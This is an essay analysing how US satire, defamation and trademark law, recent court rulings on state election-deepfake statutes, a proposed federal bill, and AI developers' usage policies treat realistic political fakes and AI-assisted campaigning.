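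Trademark cases concern whether buyers are confused about who made a product, rather than whether a story is true, as in defamation cases. VIP Products sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. Its label read "Bad Spaniels" and replaced "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a joke does not get special First Amendment protection at the outset when the seller uses the borrowed brand to identify its own goods. Courts must still decide whether buyers are likely to be confused, and the parody counts as evidence on that question.

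Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the trial court found that buyers were likely to be confused. Afterwards, the same court found that the jokes were enough to prevent confusion, according to Baker Donelson's *Bad Spaniels, Good Law?*. It still ruled against VIP for tarnishing the whiskey's reputation, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that in August 2026 an appeals court ordered judgment for VIP on that claim as well. The reason was that Jack Daniel's had not proved that the parody was likely to harm its reputation, according to IP Update's *In the doghouse?* (2026). If one court can reach opposite conclusions about a dog toy after years of evidence, a model judging whether a mock campaign advertisement would confuse people will sometimes get it wrong.

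Trademark law would rarely apply to a political fake. The D.C. Circuit rejected Farah's trademark claim because the federal statute covers commercial speech, and *Esquire* was not selling a rival book. Still, a fake's apparent source matters in politics. A fake bulletin with a broadcaster's logo falsely suggests both that an event happened and that a trusted newsroom reported it. A viewer who finds the event unlikely may believe it because of the logo.

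### What realistic video takes away

In *Falwell*, Rehnquist wrote that cartoonists had made Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw memorable in a way no photographer could have. The distortion that gives a cartoon its force also lets readers recognize it as a cartoon. A realistic video of a politician can leave out that distortion and look like a recording.

Suppose a comedian generates two clips of a senator speaking at a lectern. In the first, she proposes that her cat should approve all federal spending. In the second, she announces that she will vote to cut pensions by a tenth, a joke about her fondness for the phrase "hard choices". On the comedian's own channel, where regular viewers expect satire, a court following *Farah* would probably protect both. If a stranger then reposts the clips without the channel's name, viewers can still tell that the cat clip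 is a joke, but the pension clip looks like news because only the channel and its audience's expectations marked it as satire.

The comedian would have a good defence, because the D.C. Circuit considers the readers a work was addressed to. The stranger's defence would be weaker, because he chose a new audience and removed the clues, much as Novak removed the comments on his page. If the stranger knew the clip was fake, he also had the knowledge that actual malice requires. But suing him would be as slow and uncertain as suing the maker of the Connolly video.

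Growing familiarity with deepfakes could also lead the test to excuse more deception. If everyone learned to distrust video, the maker of a malicious fake could argue that no reasonable viewer, after time for reflection, would have believed it. Judges could avoid this by asking what a particular clip would lead viewers to believe, as they did in *Farah* when they looked at the details of the piece instead of at people's general trust in blogs. Voters who see a clip on the morning of an election may also have little time to reflect.

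### The developers' satire clauses

Anthropic's general rule on disinformation forbids users to impersonate real people or organisations in order to attribute content to them falsely or mislead audiences about its origin, but it "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The rule on elections, which bans content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or news outlet, has no satire exemption. Its examples include synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic", so the safer reading is that a realistic joke about a candidate needs a disclosure. The word "falsely" could still be read to exempt obvious satire, since an obviously absurd clip of a senator does not appear to come from her office.

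Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars impersonating an individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Read literally, the ban applies only when both conditions are met, so a satirist who omits the disclosure but does not mean to fool anyone does not break it. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, and where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

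The three American disputes over satire show how far these clauses depart from the law. None involved AI, but each author could now ask a model to draft the same piece.

| Work | In court | Under Anthropic's policy | Under Google's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hustler*'s Falwell advertisement, with "ad parody" in small print | Protected | The small print may not be clear enough, and a separate rule bans depicting incest | Disclosed, but a separate rule covers insulting others |
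| *Esquire*'s report of the book recall, unlabelled for ninety minutes | Protected | Probably barred until *Esquire* added its note, because it attributed invented quotations to Farah | Allowed if *Esquire* did not mean to deceive |
| Novak's police page, never labelled | Acquitted; no final ruling on whether it was parody | Probably barred as an undisclosed imitation of a real organisation | The impersonation clause covers only individuals; a rule on misleading claims about government applies if he meant to deceive |

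Anthropic's disclosure condition is stricter than the law, which requires no label, but a reviewer can check whether a label is there. Google's intent condition is closer to the law and more favorable to satire like *The Onion*'s, but it depends on what the user is thinking, and a user who means to deceive has an incentive to claim to be joking.

Both companies also have abuse rules that could block even labeled satire. Anthropic prohibits using its products to "shame, humiliate" or bully individuals, and Google's list includes "the insulting of others". Applied literally, either rule would cover most political cartoons. Rehnquist rejected outrageousness as a legal standard because jurors would apply it according to their own views. A model or reviewer deciding what counts as humiliation could likewise apply the rule to jokes about one party and not the other. A satire exemption attached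 only to the impersonation rule does not prevent that.

### Judging satire before anyone posts it

A model given a draft of *Esquire*'s story would have much of what the D.C. Circuit relied on. It could identify the swearing source and the invented book, and a web search would show that Farah was still promoting Corsi's work. But the draft would not show whether the story was going to *Esquire*'s blog or to a site made to look like a booksellers' trade journal. The user could tell the model, but someone planning a hoax could give the same answer. A more capable model would recognise more jokes but would still lack this information, because the text has not been published when the model writes it.

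Almost anyone would recognise Novak's "Pedophile Reform event" as a joke, but the Sixth Circuit was troubled that he later deleted Facebook comments calling his page fake and copied the police department's warning about it. Facebook could have seen him do both, but an AI developer that had reviewed every word of his original posts could not have foreseen either.

A developer can therefore apply only part of the legal test when it generates content. It can ask whether a reasonable viewer who saw the work without a caption, and did not know who made it, would think it recorded a real event. That is the right question for realistic audio and video of real people, because people share such clips without their captions and the clips still look like evidence. The developer would generate the senator and her cat, and would decline the pension clip or ask the comedian to make the joke clear in the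 clip itself.

The same question would be too strict for text. Readers do not usually treat an unsourced paragraph as proof that a senator said something, and written satire is best at deadpan imitation. A developer that required every mock press release to contain a clue that it is satire would refuse work that a court would protect. It would also prevent few deceptions, since a hoaxer can write a false press release himself. It makes more sense to write the piece and act against the user's account if he passes it off as real.

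The stricter rule for video disadvantages deadpan comedians. Their regular audience would have recognized the pension clip as satire, and the law would have allowed the comedians to publish it.

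## Election deepfake laws in court

Several American states have tried to impose strict laws on realistic fakes of politicians. The first lawsuit over California's attempt arose from a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris, then running for president, that Christopher Kohls posted on 26 July 2024. Its AI-generated narration, in Harris's voice, called her the "ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised her was both sexist and racist. Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk reposted it to more than 100 million views, according to *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people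 who distributed deceptive election media, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove it.

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. They objected to how each legislature had drafted its law, but did not hold that a state can never punish someone for faking a recording of a candidate. Minnesota can still enforce its law because the challengers there have so far lost on procedural grounds.

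### What the four laws cover

| | California, AB 2839 (2024) | Hawaii, Act 191 (2024) | Montana, SB 25 (2025) | Minnesota (as enacted in 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fakes | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or to undermine confidence in a result | Realistic fakes for or against a candidate or ballot measure that risk harming a candidate or changing votes | Deepfakes meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters | Deepfakes made public without the depicted person's consent, to injure a candidate or influence an election |
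| State of mind | Knew the content was false, or was reckless about it | Reckless | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake | Knew or reasonably should have known it was a deepfake |
| Period | From 120 days before an election, and for some fakes until 60 days after | February of an election year until the general election | 60 days before an election | 90 days before an election |
| Who may act | The government and anyone who received the fake | Officials, the person shown, candidates, groups representing voters | Complaints to a state commissioner, and lawsuits | Prosecutors, the person shown, candidates |
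| Satire and labels | Satire allowed only with a label | No satire exemption; a label exempts any fake | Satire exempt; a label exempts any fake | No exemption for either |
| Remedies | Injunctions, damages, legal fees | Criminal penalties, fines, injunctions, damages | Injunctions, damages, penalties | Criminal penalties, injunctions |

Suppose someone reposts a fake clip of a candidate two weeks before the vote, hoping to change some minds, and doesn't notice that it is fake. California and Hawaii would have had to show that the person was reckless. In Minnesota and Montana, it could be enough that the person should have noticed, which is a much lower standard than actual malice.

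### Fakes that hurt and fakes that help

Montana's legislature passed SB 25 several months after the California court first suspended AB 2839, but, like the California law, SB 25 singled out fakes that hurt a candidate. MediaPost quoted it as covering media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party or to "otherwise deceive a voter".

Dan Bartel's committee used software to add pride flags and pronoun badges to photographs of politicians, to symbolize legislation they had supported, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HLLI Sues Montana Over Restrictions on Political Speech Featuring AI-Generated Images*. A cartoonist could have made the same accusation by hand. Montana's SB 25 would have posed little risk to a supporter who used software to add a firefighter's helmet to a candidate's photograph, unless someone could show that he meant to deceive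 voters. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

Hawaii avoided this slant by covering advertisements that supported a candidate as well as those that attacked one. Its lawyers conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject, since it applied only to candidates and ballot measures, and that was enough to trigger strict scrutiny. In a footnote to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge added that the law would probably favour one side in practice anyway, because nobody sues over a fake that improves their chances. This point can't be decisive by itself, because nobody sues for defamation over praise either, and courts do not treat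 defamation law as viewpoint discrimination.

The California and Hawaii courts also objected to special treatment for some speakers. AB 2839 let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves and exempted broadcasters and websites from damages. Hawaii's Act 191 exempted most online services, broadcasters that had not helped to make the fake, and developers of the technology used to make it. A company whose model generated a fake of Hawaii's governor would therefore normally have had no duty under the act, and its own usage policy would have been the only obstacle to making the fake.

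### Harm that might happen

Defamation and fraud laws survive First Amendment challenges partly because they require real harm. AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and Act 191 required only reckless disregard of the risk of such harm. Both judges held that the laws therefore fell outside the traditional exceptions to First Amendment protection. Hawaii's lawyers conceded at a hearing that Act 191 applied even to a direct message that only one person saw.

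Laws based on likely harm are also hard to obey. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the example of a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders. The video might please her base and repel other voters, so whether it harms her depends on who sees it. California's lawyers could not apply the test consistently. Early in the case they argued that a voter might have thought the Harris video was real, but when Mendez later asked whether AB 2839 covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position.

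Mendez thought the most significant way AB 2839 went beyond older law was in who could sue. A defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation suffered. AB 2839 let any recipient sue, even over a repost, which in his words allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar". Hawaii's law did not go that far, but it let organisations sue on behalf of voters likely to be deceived.

The provision for private lawsuits in Hawaii's Act 191 helped the law's challengers get into court. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website with more than twenty million visitors a month, and Dawn O'Brien, who had about 2,700 Instagram followers, sued before Hawaii had enforced the act against them. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels", but decided not to risk it. The judge treated this self-censorship as a real injury. Even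 if the state never prosecuted her, a candidate or a voters' group might still have sued.

In Montana, State Representative Jennifer Carlson complained on 20 April 2026 about the mailer that showed her with a pride flag, and two other candidates also filed complaints. The state's commissioner of political practices, Christopher Gallus, wrote to the committee that he was investigating and set a deadline for its reply. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that he dismissed the complaints on 20 August because the mailers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire. The hearing in the committee's lawsuit was the next morning. Judge Watters held that the dismissals did not end the lawsuit. SB 25's satire exemption had led to the right result, but only after four months, which is longer than most general election campaigns for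 a state legislative seat.

### When satire needs a label

AB 2839 was stricter on satire than SB 25. It allowed a realistic parody of a candidate only if the video carried a notice that it had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". The required lettering was so large that the notice would have filled the screen in many videos, including Kohls's Harris video, so he could not have complied without making the video unwatchable.

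California argued that the label was a modest disclosure, like the sponsor line on a campaign advertisement. Mendez replied that a satirist is making a creative work, and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state then asked him to remove only the rule on lettering size. He refused, because the remaining law would have required labels from comedians but not from people who made serious fakes to deceive. He had suggested in October 2024 that a standalone labelling requirement might be constitutional, according to Eric Goldman's blog, but California had not written one.

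The label in Hawaii's Act 191 had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any others in it. If the maker had altered an existing recording, the label also had to direct viewers to the original. The state argued that satirists did not need the label, because the act covered only fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, and no reasonable viewer would believe *The Babylon Bee*. The website responded with evidence that people had often mistaken its articles for news and that fact-checkers had examined them.

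*The Babylon Bee* cited readers its satire had fooled as evidence that Act 191 threatened it. Satirists usually argue that such readers do not matter, as *Esquire* did when Joseph Farah sued it and relied on readers who had been fooled by its spoof. The judge accepted the *Bee*'s evidence, but at that stage the website only had to show that the law arguably covered its work. A court deciding whether it had actually broken the law might have agreed with the state.

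### The alternatives a state must rule out

In the Hawaii case, both sides filed expert evidence on whether a less restrictive measure would work, which shows how hard it is for a state to prove that none would.

The state's expert argued that deepfakes are highly realistic, stick in the memory and spread too fast for a correction to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and cited studies in which fact-checks by ordinary users reduced its spread. The experts largely agreed that teaching voters to recognise fakes helps. The state's expert objected only that it costs more than a ban. The judge responded by citing a Supreme Court ruling that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The legislative history did not show that lawmakers had considered any alternative.

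The finding that counter-speech would work is the weakest part of the opinion. The judge called it "a viable, less restrictive alternative" after describing mixed evidence. The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly had its effect within half a day, and it is hard to see how a media-literacy campaign could have helped its viewers that day. But one example does not prove that the alternatives would fail in general. To win on this issue, a state would need to measure how many viewers still believe a fake after a prompt correction.

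The plaintiffs' stronger argument concerned Hawaii's existing election-fraud statute, which prohibits knowingly publishing false information about the withdrawal of a candidate or about the time, date, place or means of voting. Someone who made the Connolly bulletin about a candidate in Hawaii could have faced prosecution under that statute without any deepfake law. The state did not answer this argument directly, and conceded that much of what Act 191 covered was defamation anyway. The judge held only that Hawaii had not shown its existing laws to be insufficient, and did not have to decide whether the fraud statute is constitutional in every application.

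### Takedown duties and Section 230

Unlike the other laws, AB 2655 regulated platforms. It required them to remove posts that users had reported as deepfakes of candidates close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Anyone could send a report, and a platform could leave a fake up if it carried the label the law specified.

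X and the video site Rumble challenged California's law under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. If a user posts a fake of a senator, the senator can sue the user, but a state cannot make the platform liable for leaving the post up. California had tried to reduce the conflict by allowing court orders against platforms but not damages. Goldman had predicted this would make no difference, because Section 230 blocks every kind of remedy.

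Judge Mendez agreed with X and Rumble on 5 August 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) followed two weeks later. He did not rule on their First Amendment claims. He declared that applying AB 2655 to any provider of an interactive computer service would violate Section 230, but his injunction protects only X and Rumble. Kohls and two other plaintiffs settled the same question by agreement with the state, which promised not to enforce AB 2655 against them, according to their lawyers.

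California appealed on 19 September 2025. X's side responded in March 2026, arguing that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230 and violates the First Amendment, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's summary of the brief. If the appeals court disagreed with Mendez about Section 230, the First Amendment questions he left open would come next.

Section 230 is less useful to AI developers than to the platform X because it protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provided. When a user types a sentence and a model produces a video of a senator, the company's own software has made most of the content, and courts have not settled whether the statute applies.

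### Minnesota, and how many laws remain

Minnesota's law is the oldest and most severe of the four. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes its text, which makes distributing a deepfake a crime. Kohls and State Representative Mary Franson challenged the law in September 2024. Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit agreed in February 2026 that Franson could sue. The court left the law in force, however, because of her delay.

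X brought its own challenge to Minnesota's law. In July 2025 the trial court paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided Franson's appeal, and let only the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim in December. The law applies only to those who distribute a deepfake to injure a candidate or influence an election. X had told the court that it was indifferent to its users' motives, so it could not show that it was likely to break the law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*, a running list of news about the case, had no later entry by June 2026.

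No court has decided whether Minnesota's deepfake law violates the First Amendment. The law looks unlikely to survive a challenge because it has no exemption for satire or labelled fakes, and the Eighth Circuit requires strict scrutiny for laws that regulate political speech, as it held when it struck down the state's older ban on campaign lies.

More than two dozen states had passed laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025, and most have never had to defend one in court. Courts have ruled against three others, but those rulings had limited effect. California may still enforce AB 2839 against anyone except Kohls, *The Babylon Bee* and Kelly Chang Rickert. Montana may still enforce SB 25 against anyone except Bartel and his committee, because Judge Watters followed *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who have not sued. Her order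 came twelve days into the sixty-day period before the November election, so another Montana committee with similar flyers would have had to file its own lawsuit in the time left.

The challengers to Hawaii's Act 191 won the broadest relief. Three days before the law was due to apply to the 2026 elections, a federal court barred state officials from enforcing it against anyone. But the order binds only officials, and the act also allows candidates and voters' groups to sue. A Hawaii state court hearing such a lawsuit could follow the federal ruling but would not have to.

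### A forged recording and a false claim

The states' best argument is that a forged recording differs from a false claim. If an opponent says a candidate took a bribe, voters can consider who is speaking and discount the accusation, but if they watch a video of her taking the money, they think they have seen it for themselves. In *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes*, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supported AB 2839, complained after the first ruling that the judge had missed this difference. Montana's legislators made a related point about the person in the video, comparing a deepfake in their preamble to forcing someone to say or do something on camera (Montana Legislature, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*).

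Judge Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections, but not that this made them a new category of unprotected speech. Courts had given video games and social media the same protection as older media, and he saw no reason to treat altered video differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and exploiting another person's likeness, but conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than those laws. In Hawaii, the response to the argument about the danger of deepfakes was that written lies can also be convincing and spread quickly.

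The Hawaii answer addresses speed and persuasiveness, but not the comparison to forced speech. A written lie about Carlson does not use her face, as a deepfake does. But the legislatures did not follow their own reasoning. A flattering fake puts words in a candidate's mouth just as an insulting one does, yet California and Montana mainly targeted damaging fakes. AB 2839 also covered fake footage of ballots and voting machines, to which the forced-speech comparison does not apply.

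A law that followed the forgery argument would cover any realistic, undisclosed fake of a real person, flattering or not, and only that person could sue over it. None of these rulings tested such a law. It would avoid the objections about viewpoint and about who may complain, but it would still have to exempt satire, and the legislature would have to explain what it added to existing claims for defamation and misuse of a likeness. Drafters therefore face a trade-off, since a deepfake law that stays close to the old exceptions is easier to defend but also less necessary.

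### The federal bill

In 2025, a bipartisan group of senators led by Amy Klobuchar introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), which OpenAI supports. The bill would prohibit anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of a candidate for federal office in order to influence an election or raise money. It exempts satire and parody, even if unlabelled, and news organisations that tell their audience the material is not authentic. The candidate shown could sue for an injunction and damages, but would need clear and convincing evidence.

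The drafting avoids several of the mistakes that sank the state laws:

- Fakes that praise a candidate count as well as fakes that attack one, so the bill does not discriminate by viewpoint on its face.
- It gives the right to sue to the candidate, and not to every recipient or voters' group.
- A person who reposts a fake without realising it is safe, because the bill requires knowledge.

The bill also applies only to candidates for federal office, which makes it content-based and triggers strict scrutiny. Its exemption for news organisations resembles the special treatment for broadcasters that both judges criticised. It requires an intention to influence an election, but nearly everyone who talks about a candidate in October has that intention, and it does not require proof that the fake harmed anybody. That would probably be enough for Judge Mendez to strike it down. The bill also has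 no time limit, so it would cover a fake posted a year before the vote, despite the ample time to reply.

Under the bill, the Harris video would be legal if a court agreed that it was satire, and Kohls would not need a label. Bartel's mailers would probably be legal for the same reason if they had shown candidates for Congress, though he might have to wait for a judge to say so, as he waited for the commissioner in Montana. The Connolly bulletin would be illegal if it were remade about a candidate for the US Senate, and a lawsuit over it would give the government its best chance to defend the bill as constitutional. The candidate's lawyers could describe a realistic forgery, three days before an election, with no joke in it. The defendant could still argue that the whole law is invalid because it covers so much other speech, and courts have accepted that argument from people whose own speech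 was much easier to defend.

Section 230 would not override a federal law the way it overrides state laws, since Congress can change its own statutes. But S. 1213 creates no exception to Section 230, so platforms could probably still use it as a defense if a candidate sued them for leaving a fake up. The candidate would then have to find the person who posted the fake. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

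## What the developers' policies forbid

OpenAI supports the federal bill, S. 1213, but its own rules go much further. The bill would not limit how many honest advertisements a campaign runs, but OpenAI's usage policy forbids campaigns from using ChatGPT to write them in bulk. Other developers permit this and focus their rules on deception, so one company may refuse a request that another routinely fulfills.

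The rules in force at the end of 2026 depend on the user's purpose, whether the method is deceptive, the scale of the work, and who the material depicts. Most policies combine several of these factors.

### Bans on campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". A separate help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Because the definition depends on scale as well as purpose, OpenAI does not count a stump speech as campaigning.

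Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has a broader ban. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid images made for a political campaign or meant to sway an election. The rule has no minimum volume and no exception for honest content, so a volunteer who generated one drawing of a smiling candidate for a campaign poster would break it. A newspaper cartoonist working shortly before an election would have to argue that she was commenting on it rather than trying to influence it. She might still break another guideline, which lists "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" as content that Midjourney may consider abusive.

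ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, tightened its rules during 2024. In January it still allowed clones of politicians' voices if listeners could clearly tell the clip was a parody, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). Shortly before the November election, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) announced a ban on campaigning and on mimicking the voices of candidates and elected officials. Read literally, the new rule also banned obvious parodies.

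ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, treats a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation. The company says that it reviews suspected violations in context, including the content's purpose, and that users can appeal. Government bodies need written approval before they use the service, so a county election office would need it even to have a synthetic voice read out accurate polling hours.

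### How OpenAI defines scale

OpenAI allows campaigns to use its models for staff memos, budgets, poll summaries, and drafts of speeches or scripts that a person will deliver. Campaigns may not use the models to create campaign emails, texts, robocalls or personalised advertisements, or to build chatbots that talk to voters. Using a model to write different messages for different groups of voters breaks the rules "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". So does using a model to decide which voter should receive which message, even if campaign staff write the messages themselves.

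These restrictions apply equally to all users, including private individuals and political campaigns.

OpenAI does not say how many messages count as scaled. It advises campaigns to ask whether they are generating a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging, or that automates its distribution. By that test, a supporter can get help with one Facebook post. But OpenAI's examples of prohibited uses include "posts", with no minimum number.

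It is also unclear whether "scaled" refers to the number of versions or the size of the audience. A thirty-second attack ad has one short script, but a million people may see it. OpenAI permits drafting scripts that a person will deliver, which seems to cover an ad read aloud by an actor. However, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) states that OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging includes images and video. A campaign's lawyer would probably advise against generating the finished ad with AI but might approve using it to draft the script.

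### Bans on deception

Anthropic and Google have no general rule against campaigning. Anthropic's restrictions on political deception are in two neighbouring sections of its policy. One covers deceptive campaigns of any kind, political or commercial. Anthropic prohibits using its products to:

- run fake accounts, organisations or news outlets in order to mislead people about who is speaking or how many people agree
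- hide the sponsorship of messages intended to influence public opinion or officials
- spread content through supposedly independent sites that have a common source
- plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw answers from
- build tools for any of this, or sell it as a service

The other section, on elections and government, bars false or misleading political information, mass automated calls or messages that hide their artificial origin, and content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet. It also bars suppressing turnout "through deception or intimidation".

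Suppose a student group wants a leaflet urging people to boycott a city election because both candidates support the same stadium. The argument is honest, and the First Amendment protects it. Anthropic's rule on turnout does not prohibit the leaflet, because the group is neither lying nor threatening anyone. OpenAI prohibits "demobilization activities" without limiting the ban to lies or threats, and says it acts against people who use its tools to "discourage participation". OpenAI may mean to prohibit only deception, but its wording also covers the leaflet.

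Google prohibits users from trying to deceive people by making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, or by claiming that only a human made AI-generated content. A campaign could use Google's models to write any number of honest advertisements, as long as it did not send them as spam.

SpaceXSI, formerly called xAI, develops the chatbot Grok. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August, has no section on elections and no rule against campaigning, but its general rules still cover a good deal of election deception. Users may not create fake accounts, hide their use of AI, or falsify or materially misrepresent identities, endorsements "or other information", a phrase broad enough to include a wrong polling date.

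Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI also tell users to obey the law, which brings state deepfake laws into their contracts. A user in Minnesota who makes a deepfake to influence an election there may break the developer's policy as well as the state's law. California may still enforce AB 2839 against everyone except the three plaintiffs who won protection from it. So another Californian who posts an unlabelled parody like Kohls's in the weeks before an election might breach a developer's terms when Kohls would not. If a court strikes down a state law completely, this part of the contract changes even if the developer rewrites nothing.

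### Rules about the person depicted

OpenAI also restricts the use of a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The restriction doesn't cover likenesses used with consent or in a style that nobody would mistake for a recording. It protects private individuals as fully as politicians.

SpaceXSI bans deceptively impersonating a real person and depicting someone "in a defamatory manner" or "in a false light". False light is a legal claim, recognised in some American states, for giving the public a misleading and highly offensive impression of someone, even if it does not damage their reputation. Midjourney's rule is harder to comply with because it bars images of real people that "could be used" to harass, defame or otherwise harm them, and almost any photorealistic picture of a politician could be used that way.

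The fake RTÉ bulletin would have violated most of these rules. It copied three people's faces and voices without their consent, which OpenAI's policy forbids. Anthropic's rule protects news outlets as well as individuals, so it would apply even if the newsreader had been invented. Google's impersonation rule covers only individuals, but it would still apply because the bulletin impersonated Connolly and two real journalists.

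### How Anthropic gave up its ban on campaigning

Anthropic once had a stricter rule than OpenAI has now. Its early policy barred businesses from using its products for political advocacy, lobbying or targeted campaigns to influence elections. Anthropic explained in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (February 2024) that it was being cautious because generative AI was relatively new. Under the ban, candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them.

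In the version that took effect on 6 June 2024, Anthropic prohibited all users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and from contacting officials to influence them on specific policies. The word "issue" made the ban very broad. A parent who wanted help with a letter urging the town council to repair a playground was advocating a position and, on a literal reading, lobbying. That October, Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) repeated the ban and pointed out that Claude produced only text, so it could not make deepfakes.

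Anthropic dropped the general ban in a version of its policy that took effect on 15 September 2025. Users had complained that the ban blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). The company still described the risks to elections as prominent, but it now prohibited only uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters.

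During the 2026 midterms, the targeting rule barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign could therefore ask Claude for an honest attack ad, but not for a version written for each voter in its database.

Anthropic removed the rule on 12 November 2026, nine days after the vote, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. It had announced the new text five weeks earlier in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The company had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its existing rules prohibited this but were scattered across four sections, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. It described the changes to the elections section as a further refinement of its restrictions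 on political content.

These explanations are mainly about hidden sources, which suggests that Anthropic now worries more about who appears to be speaking than about how closely a message is tailored to its reader. A campaign may give Claude a list of its supporters and ask for different letters to farmers, nurses and students. But it may not use Claude to monitor people's online activity without their consent, or to infer their political opinions from biometric data. Another rule prohibits compiling profiles of individuals for sale or disclosure without their agreement, but only when the profiles further some other prohibited use. An honest campaign that builds its own voter profiles from lawfully obtained records would probably not break this rule.

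Anthropic's previous policy listed automatically generated articles as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure of AI. According to Rijo, they are no longer on that list. A partisan newsletter can now publish Claude's articles without an editor reading them, as long as it does not mislead readers. Anthropic can also now restrict an account if it only suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one.

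### Why OpenAI kept its ban

OpenAI already banned campaigning and lobbying in March 2023, according to Futurism's *This is what it took?*. The company explained early on that it did not know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would not allow campaigning applications "until we know more". The Mozilla Foundation, which quoted this explanation, doubted that OpenAI was enforcing the ban. Mozilla's researchers had used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce campaign advertisements for several kinds of voter in about five minutes.

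OpenAI has rewritten its policies several times since then but has kept the ban. A copy of the *Usage policies* saved in November 2025 contains the same clause on campaigning as the current text. The stated reason has changed. OpenAI now says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, and its 2026 post on elections says people are still working out norms for AI in politics.

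Research could have settled whether OpenAI's old reason for the ban was sound. If studies had shown that personalised messages were no more persuasive than ordinary ones, OpenAI would have had little reason to keep the ban. The new reason is harder to test, because OpenAI has not said what evidence would show that the public had adapted. Anthropic's reason in 2024, that the technology was new, was similarly open-ended, and the company withdrew its general ban nineteen months after giving that reason.

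In practice, the two companies differ less than the term "political campaigning" suggests. Both allow policy research and help with speeches, and both prohibit fake endorsements and fake grassroots movements. They disagree mainly about honest advocacy produced in large quantities. OpenAI also refuses political advertising in ChatGPT, but that rule covers what the company publishes, not what users may create.

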